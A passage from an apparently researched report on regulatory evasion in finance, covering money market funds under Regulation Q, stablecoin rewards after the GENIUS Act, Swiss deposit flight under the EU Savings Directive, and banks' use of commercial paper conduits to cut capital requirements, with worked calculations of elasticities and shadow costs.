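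The first American money market fund, the Reserve Fund, began in 1971. It pooled small investors' money, bought short-term debt that they couldn't easily buy alone, and passed on the interest. Investors could withdraw money at short notice, much as from a savings account, but the caps on deposit interest didn't apply because the fund was not a bank. Money market funds held less than $4 billion at the end of 1977, about $45 billion two years later and about $220 billion at the end of 1982. By then Congress had told regulators to let banks offer a competing account without a cap, and the remaining caps on savings ended in 1986.

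The first fund appeared 38 years after the 1933 law. That lag is a poor measure of how hard it was to find a way round the rule, because there was little to gain from doing so for most of that time. The caps began to matter in the mid-1960s. The first fund followed roughly five years later, and the funds took another decade or so to become large.

The explanation based on substitutes does not easily account for the long wait after 1971, because savers could already buy the substitute. In 1976 and 1977, Treasury bills paid about 5%, close to the cap on ordinary savings accounts. By 1981 they paid about 14%. The funds grew rapidly once this gap opened, which suggests that evasion can start once a substitute exists, but when it becomes large depends more on the money at stake.

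### Rewards on stablecoins

A modern version of the dispute over deposit interest concerns stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, usually $1. Issuers back them with bank deposits and government debt, which earn interest. In July 2025 the United States passed the GENIUS Act, which bans issuers from passing that interest on to holders. As quoted in Perkins Coie's *Stablecoin Interest, Yield, and Rewards* (2026), the ban covers payments "solely in connection with the holding, use, or retention" of a stablecoin. Banks wanted the ban because they feared losing deposits.

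The ban applies to issuers, but most customers hold their coins through other companies. Circle issues the stablecoin USDC and shares revenue with Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, which pays rewards to its customers. This arrangement was in place before the Act, so the two companies did not have to respond to the ban. According to ABC News' *Cryptocurrency companies can keep paying interest-like rewards* (2026), Coinbase was offering up to 3.5% in October 2026, when the average American savings account paid 0.38%.

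Regulators tried to close the gap before the law took effect. In February 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a draft rule (OCC, 2026). It would have presumed that an issuer was breaking the ban if it had an arrangement with a related company that paid holders interest, unless the issuer could show otherwise. Manatt's *OCC Issues First Substantive Rulemaking Under the Genius Act* identifies two targets, the Circle and Coinbase arrangement and a similar one in which PayPal paid about 4% on a coin issued by Paxos.

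The OCC's final rule, released in October, dropped the presumption. Roll Call's *Stablecoin yield rule revives crypto vs. banking industry fight* (2026) describes this as a major change that the cryptocurrency industry had backed. The Blockchain Association, an industry group, had argued that the presumption went further than Congress intended, and it thanked the OCC for listening. The American Bankers Association complained that the rule would "preserve the status quo for crypto platforms".

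Reports differ on what exchanges may now do. ABC News says they can pass on earnings as interest-like rewards, case by case. Roll Call says they can't pay customers simply for holding, using or retaining stablecoins, but may be able to reward other activities, such as supplying coins to a pool that other people trade against. If Roll Call is right, an exchange would have to tie its rewards to some activity, and the dispute would be over how much activity is enough.

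Both the Act and the OCC's rule take effect on 18 January 2027, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). A broader bill, the Clarity Act, would ban rewards that are equivalent to bank interest, but its supporters lost a vote in Congress on 15 September, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto's DC Blowup Leaves Banks, Issuers and Exchanges Looking to SEC* (2026). The Federal Reserve may be stricter than the OCC. An AI-written news report, Basis Desk's *Coinbase Asks Fed to Permit Stablecoin Yield Rewards* (2026), says the Fed has proposed its own presumption against rewards paid through partners. It also says Coinbase, which spent $129 million on USDC rewards in the third quarter, petitioned against the proposal on 30 November.

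### The lags compared

The table is ordered roughly from fastest to slowest. "Bulk response" means that most of the activity a rule could affect had moved or stopped. Times are measured from the rule's effective date unless otherwise noted.

| Rule | Announced | Effective | First measurable response | Time to bulk response | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on stablecoin interest | Signed July 2025 | 18 January 2027 | Rewards through exchanges existed already | None needed | ABC News; Roll Call |
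| US swap rules | Definition published 13 August 2012 | First dealer duties 12 October 2012 | ICE's plan, 30 July 2012 | 3 days, for ICE's cleared energy swaps | ICE; Endrud |
| Swedish bond tax | Proposed September 1987 | 1 January 1989 | Fall in futures trading before the tax | About a week | Campbell and Froot |
| US Recourse Rule | Proposed 1997 and 2000 | 1 January 2002 (official publication 29 November 2001) | Break in issuance, 17 October 2001 | Not measured | Miller |
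| Basel III | Proposed December 2009 | In stages from 2013 | Reporting changes before the final rule | Not measured | *When and how do firms respond to proposed regulation?* |
| Swedish share tax | 24 October 1983 | 1 January 1984 | No later than 1987 | About 6 years, for large American institutions | Campbell and Froot |
| Regulation Q | 1933 | 1933, but little effect until the 1960s | First money market fund, 1971 | 10 to 15 years after the caps began to matter | Public record |

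### Does a ready substitute explain the speed?

The table fits the explanation fairly well. Firms switched around the time the rule arrived, or had nothing to switch, when the substitute was ready. The response took years when brokers had to build a business abroad or somebody had to invent a new kind of fund.

But seven cases can't establish much, especially since we know of them only because somebody noticed the evasion. The reasoning may also be circular. It is easy to call forward rate agreements a close substitute for futures after watching traders adopt them in a few months. If adoption had taken five years, an economist might have said that the market first had to develop standard terms. A fair test would be to list the available substitutes before a rule takes effect and predict the lag from that list.

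Comparisons within a single case are more convincing, because more of the circumstances are the same. Foreign investors in Swedish shares could already use London brokers, and they moved more of their trading abroad than Swedish investors did. ICE's cleared swaps, which had an equivalent futures contract, became futures in a weekend, while its uncleared swaps remained swaps. Under Regulation Q, banks with foreign branches found replacement funds within a year, but small savers had to wait for a new product. All three comparisons support the explanation, although the Swedish one also reflects the charge on Swedish investors who moved money abroad.

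Trading in Swedish government bills fell by only about 20% in the first week of the tax, compared with 85% for bonds. The smaller fall may have had more to do with the lower tax than with any shortage of substitutes, since the tax on the shortest bills was about a fifteenth of the tax on long bonds.

The number of people who have to act also affects how fast firms respond. ICE could convert 800 contracts for everyone who held them, with one regulator's approval for many of the contracts, while a money market fund had to persuade savers one household at a time. Needing many people to act can slow the response even when the instrument already exists. British banks used an existing type of bill to escape the corset, but the bills still took seven quarters to reach their peak. Holders of Swiss accounts, who could each act through a bank that already offered the alternatives, responded to the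 European Union's Savings Directive within two quarters.

Estimating the lag therefore requires knowing at least three things: whether a usable substitute exists on the day the rule is announced, how much a user gains by switching, and whether one firm can switch for everybody. The first seems to matter most for how soon the earliest response comes. Regulation Q suggests that the other two can matter more for how soon most of the response follows, since savers left most of their money in capped accounts for years after they could have moved it.

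## What happened when the EU taxed hidden Swiss accounts?

In 2005 the European Union (EU) began taxing the interest its residents earned in Swiss bank accounts that they hid from their tax authorities. Economists have measured how fast the account holders responded and found where much of the money went, a rare combination in research on evasion.

### A tax that kept the owner's name secret

EU residents normally owe tax at home on interest they earn anywhere. The home tax authority can collect it only if somebody reports the account, and Swiss banks generally didn't. Johannesen (2014), in *Tax evasion and Swiss bank deposits*, explains that Switzerland gave bank records to foreign authorities only for alleged crimes under Swiss law, which didn't include leaving income off a tax return. Switzerland had its own 35% tax on interest, but foreigners avoided it with a fiduciary deposit, in which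 a Swiss bank places the client's money with a bank in another country. About 90% of foreign-owned deposits in Swiss banks took this form. A German with a hidden account could therefore pay no tax on the interest in either country.

EU governments adopted the Savings Directive on 3 June 2003, and Switzerland signed its own agreement on 26 October 2004. The rules took effect on 1 July 2005 in the EU and in fifteen other places, including Switzerland, Jersey and the Cayman Islands. Most EU countries agreed to report interest automatically to the account holder's home country. Switzerland instead chose a withholding tax, which banks deducted before paying out the interest. The rate was 15% at first, then 20% from July 2008 and 35% from July 2011.

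Suppose a hidden account earned €10,000 of interest in the tax's first year. The bank deducted €1,500. Switzerland kept €375 of that and sent €1,125 to the owner's home country without naming the owner. Owners could avoid the deduction by letting the bank report their interest, in which case they owed only the usual tax at home. People who already declared their accounts therefore lost nothing, so any response to the tax should have come from those who didn't.

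### A third of the deposits in six months

Johannesen compared EU residents with residents of non-EU countries, whom the Directive didn't tax. The data were quarterly figures on how much the residents of each country held in foreign banks, from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. Johannesen left out deposits recorded as belonging to owners in tax havens, because many of the real owners were probably Europeans. Johannesen also left out the twelve countries that joined the EU between 2004 and 2007, because their trade and travel agreements with Switzerland changed at almost the same time as the tax began.

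EU-owned deposits in Swiss banks fell by 30 to 40% relative to other foreign deposits, after the two had followed the same trend for about ten years. The fall doesn't show in total foreign deposits, which grew faster after 2005 than before. EU-owned deposits dropped by 10 to 20% in the three months before the tax began, and the rest of the fall was over by the end of September. Because the figures are quarterly, the whole move could have happened on 30 June and 1 July.

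Depositors had known the terms since at least October 2004, but they had no reason to leave before July 2005 because they paid no tax until then. The deposits that left did so almost at once. After September the two groups grew roughly in parallel again, and the gap between them remained until the data ended in early 2008, so a constant rate of decay would describe this response poorly.

Johannesen found smaller falls, mostly of 15 to 30%, in Luxembourg, Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man. Some of these estimates were too imprecise to show whether the tax had any effect. The falls may have been smaller because investment funds, which the tax didn't cover, owned more of the deposits there.

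### Working out the elasticity

The tax left owners with €85 of every €100 in interest, which cut the return they kept by 15%. If deposits fall by 30% as a result, the elasticity is 30/15 = 2, and if they fall by 40%, it is 2.7. Johannesen reports 2 to 2.5. For changes this large, the answer depends somewhat on the method. Economists often use the ratio of the changes in logarithms instead, which gives ln(0.7)/ln(0.85) = 2.2 for the 30% fall and ln(0.6)/ln(0.85) = 3.1 for the 40% fall.

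The elasticity for hidden deposits alone was probably higher. If half the deposits belonged to companies and honest savers who didn't respond, the hidden half must have fallen by 60 to 80%, which gives an elasticity of roughly 4 to 5. The estimate may also miss some of the outflow, because other EU countries began reporting interest on the same day, and people with hidden accounts there may have moved money into Switzerland.

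But owners knew that the rate would rise to 35%. If they were already responding to that rate, a 30 to 40% fall implies an elasticity of only about 1. Johannesen thinks an elasticity of 2 to 2.5 is more likely to be too low than too high, partly because owners waited until just before the tax began to respond and might have waited for the later increases too.

### Where the money went

Account holders could escape the tax by moving their money to a haven outside the Directive. Johannesen had figures for two such havens, Macao and Panama. In one statistical model, EU-owned deposits there roughly quadrupled, but in another the rise was much smaller and could have been chance. The first estimate is more believable because the second model uses logarithms and so has to drop every zero, and residents of several EU countries had no deposits in these havens before 2005. Still, deposits there started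 so small that a fourfold rise would explain only a small part of the Swiss loss. Johannesen had no such figures for Hong Kong or Singapore.

Owners could also keep their money in the same Swiss bank and put it in the name of a shell company, which exists only on paper. The tax applied to interest paid directly to individuals, so a French saver could buy a Panamanian company, transfer the account to it and receive the interest untaxed. Johannesen estimates that the Directive raised Swiss deposits recorded as Panamanian by between 64% and 129%, depending on the model. There was no similar rise for the British Virgin Islands, another popular place to register such companies.

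Martínez-Toledano and Roussille (2024), in *Tax Evasion and the “Swiss Cheese” Regulation*, found the same shift in data from the Swiss central bank. The share of fiduciary deposits that EU residents held in their own names fell from about 25% in 2004 to 15% in 2005. They attribute the fall to shell companies, but the share would also have fallen if EU residents had taken their money out of Switzerland.

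The other owners' shares give a rough indication of whether EU residents changed the names on their accounts or withdrew their money. Non-EU residents outside the havens held 25.5% of deposits before the tax. That share would have stayed the same if EU residents had only changed the names, and risen to about 29% if they had all withdrawn their money. It rose to 27%, which suggests some of each. This calculation assumes that the other deposits would have grown at the same rate without the tax.

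Fiduciary deposits made up only about a tenth of European households' Swiss assets. Most of the rest was in custody accounts, where a bank looks after a client's shares and bonds. The share of foreigners' securities held in individuals' own names also fell, by 4 percentage points in the six months around the start of the tax, about four times as fast as usual.

The remaining way to avoid the tax was to sell bonds and buy shares, since the Directive covered interest but not dividends. Interest-bearing assets were only 45% of offshore wealth in Switzerland in January 2005, so more than half of that wealth was already outside the Directive's scope. Martínez-Toledano and Roussille report that the interest-bearing share of foreigners' portfolios fell by 8 percentage points between when Switzerland signed and when the tax began. (Their main text gives a slightly larger fall, from 47% to 38%.) Swiss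 residents, whom the tax didn't affect, made no such change. By the end of 2007 the share was 26% for foreigners and 42% for Swiss residents.

The shift from bonds to shares began about half a year before deposits started to move. Perhaps investors bought shares as their bonds matured, while depositors could wait until the last day. Buying shares may also have been a less attractive way to avoid the tax than using a shell company, because shares are riskier than bonds.

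Some owners may have brought their money home and declared it. Johannesen tested this by comparing savers from countries with different tax rates. Greece taxed interest at 10%, so a Greek saver facing the 15% Swiss tax would have paid 5 points less by moving the account home. A Dane in the top bracket, taxed at 47%, would have paid 32 points more. If many people had brought money home, deposits should have fallen most among savers from low-tax countries. The estimated fall was about 40% at a home tax rate of 10% and 33% at a rate of 47%, a difference that could be due to chance. Large-scale repatriation is therefore unlikely, though a modest amount is possible.

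### How much wealth the tax reached

Martínez-Toledano and Roussille estimate that in 2006, 8% of EU residents' wealth in Switzerland was either taxed under the Directive or declared. The share rose to 12% in 2011 and 27% in 2013, which left 73% undeclared and untaxed eight years after the tax began.

Swiss authorities published the interest that the Directive covered, but not the value of the accounts. Martínez-Toledano and Roussille therefore estimated the value by assuming a rate of return. For 2013 they used 2.1%, so €21 of interest implied €1,000 of assets. They added the other assets that people who declared would also have had to reveal, and compared the total with the roughly $1.3 trillion that EU residents held in Switzerland. They consider the resulting 27% share an upper limit, because wealthy investors with professional advice probably earned more than 2.1%, and a higher assumed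 return would give a smaller share.

The Directive's reach was small from the start, because much of the money had already moved or was never covered. It later grew, whereas patch decay would have made it shrink. A calculation that used 2006 as the baseline would put the remaining effect in 2013 at more than 300%, and would miss the earlier evasion. The later growth also had causes besides the Directive.

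### Why more people declared

Most of the increase came from people who declared their accounts, not from people who paid the Swiss tax. Martínez-Toledano and Roussille model the choice as a comparison of two costs. Declaring costs the home tax plus any penalty for past evasion. The expected cost of hiding is

p × (home tax + penalty if caught) + (1 − p) × Swiss tax × s,

where p is the chance of being caught and s is the share of the income that the Swiss tax covers. The table applies this to €100 of interest, with invented figures: a home tax of €30, a penalty of €10 for owners who come forward, a penalty of €50 for those who are caught and a 2% chance of being caught.

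| Situation | Cost of hiding | Cost of declaring |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss tax of 15% | €16.30 | €40 |
| Swiss tax of 35% | €35.90 | €40 |
| Swiss tax of 35%, amnesty at home | €35.90 | €30 |
| Same, but a shell company owns the account | €1.60 | €30 |

In this example, it takes both the higher Swiss rate and the amnesty to make the owner declare. They don't affect an owner with a shell company, who doesn't pay the Swiss tax. This may be why the owners who declared tended to have smaller accounts. In most countries, the average declared account was worth less than the average financial wealth of the richest 1%.

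To see which policies mattered most, Martínez-Toledano and Roussille compared declared interest as a share of all interest declared or taxed across 25 EU countries from 2006 to 2013. This share tended to rise by 0.87 percentage points for each point that the Swiss tax rose relative to the home tax, so the increase in the Swiss tax from 15% to 35% would account for about 17 points. A treaty under which Switzerland would share bank records on request added about 10 points, a permanent disclosure programme 11 and a temporary amnesty 8. They conclude that account holders declared their interest mainly for financial reasons.

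The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than these numbers make it look. The Swiss rate rose for every country on the same dates, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other changes in those years. When Martínez-Toledano and Roussille allow for a steady upward trend, the estimated tax effect shrinks by more than three quarters and the treaty effect disappears. When they allow for each year separately, the tax effect is no longer statistically significant. The result for permanent disclosure programmes still holds after allowing for the common trend, but it comes from comparing countries that may differ in other ways.

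### The study that found no effect

An earlier study, Hemmelgarn and Nicodème's *Tax Co-ordination in Europe* (2009), found instead that the Directive had no measurable effect on savings. They worked at the European Commission, the EU's executive, and acknowledged that their data were poor. Their figures on household interest ended in 2006 and included interest earned at home, which the Directive didn't affect. Their results were also sensitive to how they measured a country's size. When they used national income instead of population, the estimated effect on interest received changed from clearly positive to slightly negative.

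Hemmelgarn and Nicodème also had bank deposit figures, but no comparison group of non-EU owners. Countries that chose the withholding tax held 35.0% of EU residents' foreign deposits in mid-2003 and 29.3% in mid-2005, and the share was stable afterwards. Because the fall came before the tax started, they didn't count it as an effect of the tax, though they noted that investors might have moved their money early.

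They were probably right about some of it, since Johannesen found the first outflow from Switzerland in the last three months of that period. The earlier part of the fall is harder to explain. Swiss deposits owned by EU and non-EU residents moved together until April 2005, so the earlier money either left other countries, such as Luxembourg, or left for reasons that had little to do with the Directive.

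They also report that Switzerland alone passed on €256 million of the tax in 2006 and €298 million in 2007. This raises a doubt about the later study, because Martínez-Toledano and Roussille put the revenue of all EU countries at an average of only $104 million a year. Either amount is tiny compared with the wealth involved.

### What the Commission knew

According to Johannesen, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the Council* (2008) emphasised that savers could avoid the tax by moving assets to a country outside the Directive, transferring them to a company or trust, or buying structured products. Structured products are investments that can behave much like a bond, but their return didn't legally count as interest.

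The evidence on what officials knew before 2005 is mostly indirect. Agence Europe's *Commission suggests ways to remedy failings in implementing rules on savings taxation* (2008) reported that people had known of the failings since the EU adopted the rules, but didn't say how many. The EU would have had little reason to negotiate with fifteen other places unless it expected money to move abroad. The Directive also had a provision for certain intermediary entities, so its drafters had presumably thought about indirect ownership.

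Officials therefore probably knew of at least two of the three routes in advance. The evidence that they knew about structured products is weaker. In its proposal of November 2008, the European Commission (2008) said that the need for refinements was apparent when the Directive began to apply in 2005, and linked this need to developments in savings products and investors' behaviour. The earliest legal article that Hemmelgarn and Nicodème cite on the loopholes is from 2006, but some investors had started moving out of interest-bearing assets in October 2004.

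The proposal would have required banks to identify the real owners behind certain trusts and companies, and would have covered some structured products and life insurance. Ordinary shares would still have been exempt. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) still listed shares, derivatives and shell companies as gaps in the Directive, and the EU did not replace the Directive until November 2015.

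### Treaties and automatic exchange

In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to share bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, but almost a third of these were with other havens. To request information under a treaty, a government had to name the person it suspected and show good grounds for the suspicion. The United States had more than 80 tax treaties but made only 894 requests under them between 2006 and 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted to having over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

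Johannesen and Zucman compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty with pairs that didn't. A treaty between, say, France and Switzerland reduced French deposits in Switzerland by about 11%, mostly from the second quarter after signing. If tax evaders owned half the deposits, they withdrew about 22% of their money. So some people responded even to a small risk of discovery, but most of the hidden money probably stayed where it was.

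The money that left seems to have gone mainly to other havens. Johannesen and Zucman found no sign that much of it went home, and total deposits in tax havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. When a country signed one more treaty, its residents' deposits rose by about 1.8% in each haven that had no treaty with that country and didn't take part in the Savings Directive. Havens that did take part gained nothing. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the international standard and lost about 15% of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained about 60%.

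They also found that the treaties did not make people declare more of their Swiss interest. The declared share rose between 2006 and 2011, but it rose just as much for countries that had no new treaty with Switzerland. Martínez-Toledano and Roussille find a 10-point treaty effect, but it disappears once they allow for a general upward trend, so the two studies largely agree.

The Directive was replaced by automatic exchange, in which banks regularly report foreigners' accounts to the owners' home countries without being asked. More than 100 countries, including Switzerland, had joined by 2017. Account holders can no longer stay anonymous by paying a withholding tax, and far fewer havens remain outside the system.

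Martínez-Toledano and Roussille ended their data in 2013 so that early responses to automatic exchange wouldn't distort their results. This means they didn't measure its effect on deposits, but they do identify gaps in its rules. In January 2024 the system still left out cryptocurrencies and real estate, so owners could again move their money into assets that nobody reported. They could also set up a shell bank, a private financial institution that they own and control. Because the system relies on financial institutions to report their customers, the owner of a shell bank is both the customer and the person in charge of the reporting.

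## What does evasion cost, and what does cheap evasion say about a rule?

A French saver who bought a Panamanian company to escape the Swiss withholding tax presumably expected the company to cost less than the tax. The amount people pay to get round a rule is therefore a minimum for what complying would have cost them. Economists have used similar reasoning to estimate what capital requirements cost banks from the price of a loophole that American and European banks used on a large scale before the 2008 crisis.

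### How a commercial paper conduit works

Commercial paper is a short-term IOU, much like the bills that British banks used to escape the corset. An asset-backed commercial paper conduit is a company that holds loans or securities and pays for them by selling commercial paper.

Suppose a bank sells $100 of four-year company loans to a conduit it has set up. The conduit raises the $100 by selling 30-day paper, mostly to money market funds, and sells new paper each month to repay the old. The bank, as the conduit's sponsor, guarantees that investors will get their money if the conduit can't sell new paper. In return, the bank charges a fee or keeps the interest left after the conduit pays its investors.

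The capital requirement depended on the wording of the guarantee. Under a credit guarantee, the bank pays even if the loans default, so regulators treated the loans as if the bank still owned them. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank pays only if the loans are not in default. Regulators required little or no capital for these because investors would, at least in principle, bear the credit losses.

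Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, explain how banks made the two guarantees nearly identical in practice. The banks defined default as, for example, a fall in an asset's credit rating below a set grade. Ratings usually fall slowly and with plenty of warning, and half the outstanding commercial paper matured within 28 days, so worried investors could stop buying new paper and collect in full from the bank before the assets were officially in default. When investors ran in August 2007, nobody with a liquidity guarantee lost money.

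| Where the bank puts $100 of company loans | Share that counts | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| On its balance sheet | 100% | $8 |
| Conduit with a credit guarantee | 100% | $8 |
| Conduit with a liquidity guarantee, before 2004 | 0% | $0 |
| The same, United States after the 2004 rule | 10% | $0.80 |
| The same, European banks on Basel II's standard method | 20% | $1.60 |

The real saving was slightly smaller, because most conduits also had a credit guarantee on 5 to 10% of their assets.

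### Did the capital rules cause the growth?

Acharya and colleagues think they were an important cause, partly because of the timing. The energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001 after hiding debts in similar vehicles. American accounting standard-setters then reviewed whether banks should count conduits' assets as their own, which threatened to raise capital requirements. Conduit paper had been growing for years but stayed flat from late 2001 to late 2004. In July 2004 bank regulators decided to keep conduit assets out of risk-weighted assets permanently and set the 10% charge. The amount of paper outstanding doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007.

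The 10% charge tightened the rules, since banks had not needed to hold capital against liquidity guarantees before. Growth probably resumed because banks had feared something much stricter.

Banks also faced the leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights. The new accounting rule would have added conduit assets to that ratio unless a third party took on the conduit's expected loss. Defaults had been so rare that the expected loss was tiny. Banks passed it to investors by selling notes worth only about 0.1% of a conduit's assets, or $1 million for a $1 billion conduit, and kept the rest of the risk. Bank of America's largest conduit issued such notes in October 2003, nine months after the accounting rule came out and two months before its final version.

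The timing evidence has weaknesses. *Market Discipline and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Chen, 2022) dates the accountants' proposal to mid-2002, some months after the growth had stopped, so the 2001 recession may have contributed to the halt. The location of the growth is a bigger problem. *Revenge of the Steamroller*, by Arteta, Carey and colleagues, reports that paper from European banks' vehicles rose from about $200 billion in 1999 to almost $700 billion in early 2007, while American banks' vehicles grew relatively little. The American decision in 2004 didn't cover those European banks, so it can't explain much of their growth.

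Comparisons between banks are more persuasive. Acharya and colleagues studied 126 large American and European banks from 2000 to 2006 and found that banks with less economic capital, measured as equity divided by total assets without risk weights, used conduits more heavily. A bank whose ratio was 2.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) lower tended to have more liquidity-guaranteed paper, by about 10% of its equity. The average bank had paper worth 25% of its equity. They found no clear link with the regulatory ratio, but conduits kept that ratio higher, so it was a poor guide to which banks were short of capital. Economic capital also had no link with the use of conduits with credit guarantees, which did not reduce the capital a bank had to hold. This last result is probably their best evidence, because a bank that only wanted short-term funding could have used either guarantee.

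Regulators in Spain and Portugal required full capital for loans in conduits, and no Spanish or Portuguese bank sponsored one. This fits the same explanation, but the numbers are small. Arteta and colleagues counted the large banks that sponsored vehicles investing mainly in securities in mid-2007, and found none among the seven in Spain and three in Portugal. About a quarter of large banks elsewhere were sponsors, so if these ten had been equally likely to take part, there would have been about a 5% chance that none did. However, none of the 26 large banks in Austria, Finland, Greece, Ireland, Luxembourg, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland was a sponsor either, even though Acharya and colleagues name only Spain and Portugal as exceptions to the usual capital relief. Spanish and Portuguese banks might therefore have stayed out even without the full capital requirement.

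Arteta and colleagues found no evidence that capital rules affected which banks sponsored these securities vehicles. Government-controlled German banks were especially likely to sponsor them, and banks with better pay practices were less likely. To reconcile this with the other study, Arteta and colleagues suggest that banks moved ordinary lending into conduits to save capital but had other reasons for taking risks on securities. Gallo (2024) notes that investors' demand for safe assets may also have contributed. Regulatory arbitrage therefore explains some of the $1.3 trillion, but nobody has established how much.

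### A small profit and a large loss

Under an 8% capital requirement, a bank needs $80 million of its owners' money for every $1 billion of loans. Acharya and colleagues assume that owners expect a return 5 percentage points higher than lenders do, so this capital costs an extra $4 million a year. Few banks published what they earned from conduits, but Deutsche Bank and Bank of New York Mellon each reported revenue of about 0.1% of the amount they had committed, or $1 million per $1 billion. A $1 billion conduit that made $1 million a year with no capital would therefore have lost $3 million a year with full capital.

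On the same figures, the 10% charge cost $0.4 million and left a profit of $0.6 million. A 25% charge would have removed the profit. Regulators could perhaps have stopped the practice without raising the charge to 100%. However, two banks' revenues are weak evidence, and a bank with another use for its conduit might have continued anyway.

When the run came, the losses were far larger than these profits. Acharya and colleagues had no data on what most conduits' assets lost, so they assumed loss rates of 5% and 15%. At those rates, sponsors would have lost $68 billion to $204 billion, including about $51 billion to $154 billion at commercial banks, while outside investors would have lost only $1.7 billion to $5.2 billion. Even 15% may be too low for some banks, since State Street's reported loss on its conduits implied a rate of 22.6%.

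### Working out the shadow cost

The shadow cost of a capital requirement is the profit a bank loses when regulators tighten it slightly. Kisin and Manela (2016), in *The Shadow Cost of Bank Capital Requirements*, estimated it from what banks paid to use conduits. A profit-seeking bank keeps moving loans into conduits while the capital relief is worth more than it costs, and stops when the two are equal. Let α be the extra yearly cost of holding a dollar of assets in a conduit, K<sub>θ</sub> the rise in the bank's regulatory ratio as the share of assets in conduits (θ) increases, and λ the shadow cost. At the stopping point,

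α = λ × K<sub>θ</sub>, so λ = α / K<sub>θ</sub>.

Suppose a bank has $9 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 9%. It moves $1 billion of loans into a conduit, where only 10% of their value counts toward risk-weighted assets. Risk-weighted assets fall to $99.1 billion, and the ratio rises by 0.082 percentage points. If conduit paper costs 0.04 percentage points more than the bank's ordinary paper, or 0.026 after tax, the move costs $260,000 a year. At that rate, raising the ratio by a full percentage point through conduits costs about $3.2 million a year ($260,000 / 0.082), so a requirement one point higher should cost the bank about the same.

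Kisin and Manela estimated the real α from the gap between interest rates on 30-day paper issued by conduits and by financial companies, after tax at 35%. They applied the method to 18 American bank holding companies that gave liquidity guarantees between late 2002 and mid-2007. Raising required capital by one percentage point would have cost the participating banks about $220 million a year in total, and the average bank $14 million. In a summary of the study, Manela puts the average cost at 0.4% of a bank's annual profit.

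The interest gap may leave out some costs of using conduits, so Kisin and Manela also calculated an upper bound. A bank wouldn't pay more for relief through a conduit than for the same relief from raising real equity. They assumed a deliberately inflated cost of equity, calculated the ceiling for each bank and used the lowest. Manela reports an upper bound of about $140 million for the average bank, which would imply a total of more than $2 billion. But in a 2015 presentation of the work, Kisin and Manela gave an upper bound of about $1 billion for all the banks together.

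The method assumes that the requirement constrains the banks. The 18 banks had an average ratio of 9%, against 13.3% for other American bank holding companies, so they were closer to the limit. But a bank needed only 6% to count as well capitalised, and one three points above that may be under little pressure. The formula cannot show whether the requirement constrains a bank, because it gives a positive shadow cost for any bank that uses conduits. As a check, Kisin and Manela showed that the estimate rises only slightly for banks nearer the minimum. This offers little reassurance, because the formula divides by the bank's own ratio and would give slightly higher figures for those banks even if the requirement did not constrain them.

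The estimates also depend on risk weights. The presentation shows estimates about 50% lower if most conduit assets had high risk weights, and up to 150% higher if they had the lowest.

### Ten points of requirement for one point of capital

This low shadow cost is puzzling because banks fought hard against higher requirements. Kisin and Manela attribute it to how easily banks could avoid the requirement. They infer that regulators would have had to raise the requirement by 10 percentage points to raise banks' economic capital by one percentage point.

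Comparing the cost of a tighter rule with the cost of real equity shows roughly how much real capital the rule adds. Suppose the bank in the example has $150 billion of total assets, or $100 billion after risk weighting. Raising its economic capital by one percentage point means replacing $1.5 billion of debt with equity. Even if investors are otherwise indifferent between the two, the bank loses a tax deduction, because interest is deductible and dividends are not. At 5% interest and a 35% tax rate, that costs $26 million a year. If tightening the rule by a point costs only $3.2 million, the bank must be meeting most of the requirement in some cheaper way. On these invented figures, it adds about an eighth of a point of real capital. In Kisin and Manela's data, the figure is about a tenth.

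Another possible explanation is that equity is cheap. Kashyap, Stein and Hanson, whose work had funding from a bank association, used a model to estimate that two more percentage points of equity would cost only 0.05 to 0.09% of a bank's funding, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Besides Failing Corporate Finance 101, Holtz-Eakin’s Attack on Dodd-Frank*. Alnahedh and Bhagat found a much larger effect in *Impact of Bank Equity Capital on Bank Cost of Capital*. Among 178 American bank holding companies between 1994 and 2014, ten more percentage points of equity raised the cost of capital by 0.92 percentage points. The table applies each estimate to the same invented bank.

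| One more percentage point of | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Required capital, baseline shadow cost | $3.2 million |
| Required capital, at ten times the baseline, as in Manela's upper bound | $32 million |
| Real equity, lost tax deduction only | $26 million |
| Real equity, Kashyap and colleagues | $38 million to $68 million |
| Real equity, Alnahedh and Bhagat | $138 million |

Cheap equity can't explain the baseline estimate, because even the lowest cost of real equity is eight times the shadow cost. At the upper bound, most of that difference disappears unless Alnahedh and Bhagat are right, but this is partly because the upper bound is derived from the cost of equity. The ten-for-one result therefore depends heavily on whether the interest gap measures what conduits actually cost the banks.

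There is some reason to doubt that it does. In the example, a bank that moves $1 billion of loans under the 10% charge avoids $72 million of capital at a cost of $260,000 a year, or about a third of a cent per dollar. If a dollar of equity costs an extra 5 cents, as Acharya and colleagues assume, the bank should move every loan it can. Yet the 18 banks held only 1 to 3% of their assets in conduits. Something else must have limited them, perhaps limited investor demand for the paper, the trouble of packaging loans or fear of a run. Each of those would raise the true shadow cost. A bank that already had enough capital would also have stopped early, but its true shadow cost would be close to zero.

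A bank that had kept the same loans on its balance sheet would have borne the same asset losses after 2007, so those losses should not be counted as a cost of evasion. The conduit added the risk of having to replace billions of dollars of funding within weeks.

Manela predicted that the higher American requirements of January 2015 would have a negligible effect on banks' profits and economic capital, because banks seemed able to neutralise them. The data can't establish this, since they show the cost of using the conduit exemption, which regulators had abolished in January 2010. The prediction would hold only if banks had other ways round the rules that were about as cheap.

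### Did shareholders discipline the banks?

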